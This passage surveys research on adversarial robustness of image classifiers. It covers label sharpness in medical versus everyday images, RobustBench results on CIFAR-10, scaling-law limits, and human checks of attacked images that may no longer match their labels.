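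Loss of information matters at saturation level ∞ but is a smaller concern up to level 16, where ordinary training still reaches 92.9% accuracy. The results also rely heavily on one training method and on ℓ∞ perturbations. Rounding protects much less against ℓ2 perturbations, so saturation might help less against them too.

### Medical scans and everyday images

In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) looked for a property that predicts robustness across datasets. They compared seven sets of medical scans with four sets of everyday images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels and gave every task two classes. The medical tasks included finding tumours in brain scans and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays.

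Their measure is called label sharpness. For two classes it is

K = 1 / (smallest ℓ2 distance between two images with different labels),

calculated from a sample of 1,000 images. It is the inverse of class separation, so a high value means that two very similar images can have different labels. K was typically about 2.5 times as high for the medical sets. This makes sense, because a small tumour can change the label of a scan while leaving most of the image the same.

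Konz and Mazurowski trained six network architectures on each set, attacked them with the fast gradient sign method at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and measured how much the loss increased. The loss generally increased more for networks trained on medical scans. The correlation between K and the increase in loss ranged from 0.18 to 0.77, depending on the architecture and the budget, and was weakest at the largest budget for every architecture.

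K accounts for about 59% of the variation in damage where the correlation is 0.77, and about 3% where it is 0.18. With only eleven datasets in two groups, K could partly reflect some other difference between medical and everyday images. The attack takes a single step, and the increase in loss does not measure distance to the boundary, because the loss can rise without a change in the predicted label.

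They also derive a lower bound on the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary that is proportional to 1/K. The derivation requires the network to change no faster than the labels do, which they prove only for pairs of images from the data distribution. A perturbed image usually lies outside that distribution, where a network can change much faster, as an earlier section showed with leftover initial weights. The bound therefore applies to networks that also meet this condition outside the distribution, and an ordinary network's average distance may be smaller.

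In the studies that Xiong and colleagues survey, networks also tend to be more robust when the examples within each class lie close together, and less robust when some training labels are wrong. They also note that most studies analyse one property at a time, although changing one usually changes others. For example, using fewer features to lower the dimension can also bring the classes closer together. Saturation likewise changes the contrast, the distance between classes and the room for perturbations at once.

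### The remaining gap on CIFAR-10

Robust accuracy on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images has risen a lot since these experiments. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed the leaderboard's 98 adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. The best network without robust training had a clean accuracy of 99.5%. The 98 networks date from 2018 to 2024, so a better one may exist outside the leaderboard.

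Ding and colleagues measured 43.2% in 2019 on the same data distribution, so at least 32 points of the shortfall at that time came from the network and its training, and the saturated images were partly easier to learn from. But the difference between datasets remains. A small network for MNIST had a robust accuracy of 95.1% at a budget of 0.3, and the best network for CIFAR-10 has a lower robust accuracy at about a tenth of that budget.

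Most of the improvement came from larger networks and much more data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71% by training on 500 million images, nearly all of them synthetic. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then raised this to 75.28% without further training by replacing any internal feature close to its average value with the average. This erases small changes in the features, much as rounding erases small changes in pixels. It also makes the network's gradient zero in places, which can hinder an attack without moving the boundary, so part of the gain may not be real.

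To estimate how far larger networks and more data could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted the loss with a formula. For perfect synthetic images it is

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains. Converted to accuracy, the formula levels off at about 90%. The estimated cost of getting there is 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network took somewhat over 10²¹. An extrapolation over that many orders of magnitude is very uncertain.

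A limit of 90% could mean that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, and for 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

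Invalid images therefore account for about 7 of the network's 26 percentage points of error, or about 28%. The other 19 points are errors on images that at least one person or GPT-4 could still recognise. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, robust accuracy rose only from 73.71% to 79.49%. So most of the remaining gap comes from the network and its training, although closing it with current methods may be impractical.

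On average, the three people classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit from the formula. The agreement could be a coincidence, since the study had only three participants, all from the research team. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so some of the invalid images may have been hard to recognise anyway.

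The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues that perturbations made for robust networks fool people more easily than those made for ordinary networks. As networks improve, attacks may more often have to change what an image shows, which would make a larger share of the remaining errors invalid.

Because of the invalid images, the separation that Yang and colleagues measured may not leave room for a perfect classifier at a budget of 0.031. They compared only photographs in the dataset. If a perturbation of 0.031 can turn a photograph of a horse into something that people call a dog, then a "dog" image lies within 0.031 of the horse, even though the dataset doesn't contain it.
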